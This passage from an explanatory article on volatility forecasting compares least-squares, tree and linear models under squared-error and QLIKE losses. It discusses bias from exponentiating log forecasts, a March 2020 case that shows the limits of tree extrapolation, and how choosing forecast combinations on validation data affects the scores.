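| Least squares | 61.6% | 22.1% | 0.425 | 0.333 |
| Weighted least squares | 37.9% | 73.1% | 0.432 | 0.314 |

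Audrino and Chassot take this as a warning against ordinary least squares when the user cares about the tail risks that QLIKE penalises. The result may have a simpler explanation, because they exponentiated the log forecasts without correcting for the resulting bias. If the ordinary fit was right on average on the log scale, raising all its forecasts by about 9% would have increased the squared log error by 0.007 and reduced QLIKE by about 0.02, almost exactly the differences in the table. Weighting may therefore have helped mainly by raising the forecasts, which a smearing factor would have done directly.

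*Estimation History and Retransformation in Machine-Learning Range-Variance Forecasting* did use smearing, and it also reports individual forecasts. Its boosted trees and linear regressions use the same 18 predictors and minimise squared errors on the log scale. The table shows the forecasts made on 12 March 2020 for a fund that tracks the S&P 500. Over the next five days, the annualised variance was 0.755, a volatility of 87%.

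| Model and training history | Forecast | Squared error | QLIKE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, latest 1,008 days | 5.04 | 18.3 | 1.05 |
| Trees, latest 1,008 days | 0.058 | 0.49 | 9.5 |
| Linear, all data since 2004 | 1.49 | 0.54 | 0.19 |
| Trees, all data since 2004 | 0.307 | 0.20 | 0.56 |

A regression tree predicts averages of outcomes in its training data, so it can't forecast much beyond the highest variance it was trained on. That maximum was 0.14 in the shorter history and 0.97 in the longer one, which included 2008. This is why more history helped the trees so much in 2020. The linear model has no such ceiling and extrapolated too far, to a volatility of more than 200%. With either history, the trees had the lower squared error that day and the linear model had the lower QLIKE.

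The full results for the 21 funds and shares show the same reversal. With the longer history, the linear model had the lower QLIKE, but its MSE was almost twice that of the trees. One oil fund accounted for 95% of the MSE gap, and forecasts from one date in April 2020 accounted for two thirds of it. The gap was not statistically significant.

The study also fitted the linear model directly by QLIKE, which needs no conversion. Its average QLIKE was −3.2070, compared with −3.2065 for the smeared log fit and −3.1962 for the log fit without smearing. Once the level was right, the choice of fitting loss barely affected the score. Correcting the level can also worsen the score. Multiplying GARCH forecasts by their average past ratio of outcome to forecast raised QLIKE by about 0.006, probably because GARCH already forecasts variance directly and the extra factor mostly added noise.

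### Choosing settings on validation data

Researchers also use a loss to choose settings, such as when to stop training or how to combine forecasts, usually by comparing results on validation data held back from fitting. *Deployment-Side Adaptiveness in Multi-Horizon Volatility Forecasting* examined this stage separately. It trained five kinds of model to forecast the log realised variance of 20 shares over the next 10, 20 or 30 days. A trained model could forecast the whole path at once, or forecast a few days at a time, using each set of forecasts as data for the next. The study chose among these procedures and combinations of them by squared log error on the validation data.

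Combinations with weights learned by least squares often reduced the test MSE the most. For PatchTST, a transformer network, a learned combination of three procedures cut the median MSE by 16%, while a simple average of three cut it by 5%. But simple averages were more likely to improve QLIKE as well.

The study doesn't isolate the cause, but the level of the forecasts could again be part of it. The learned weights don't have to add up to one, so they can raise or lower every log forecast. QLIKE would penalize a downward shift more heavily, particularly because the study converted the forecasts to variances without a correction. Choosing the combination by validation QLIKE would account for this without retraining the model.
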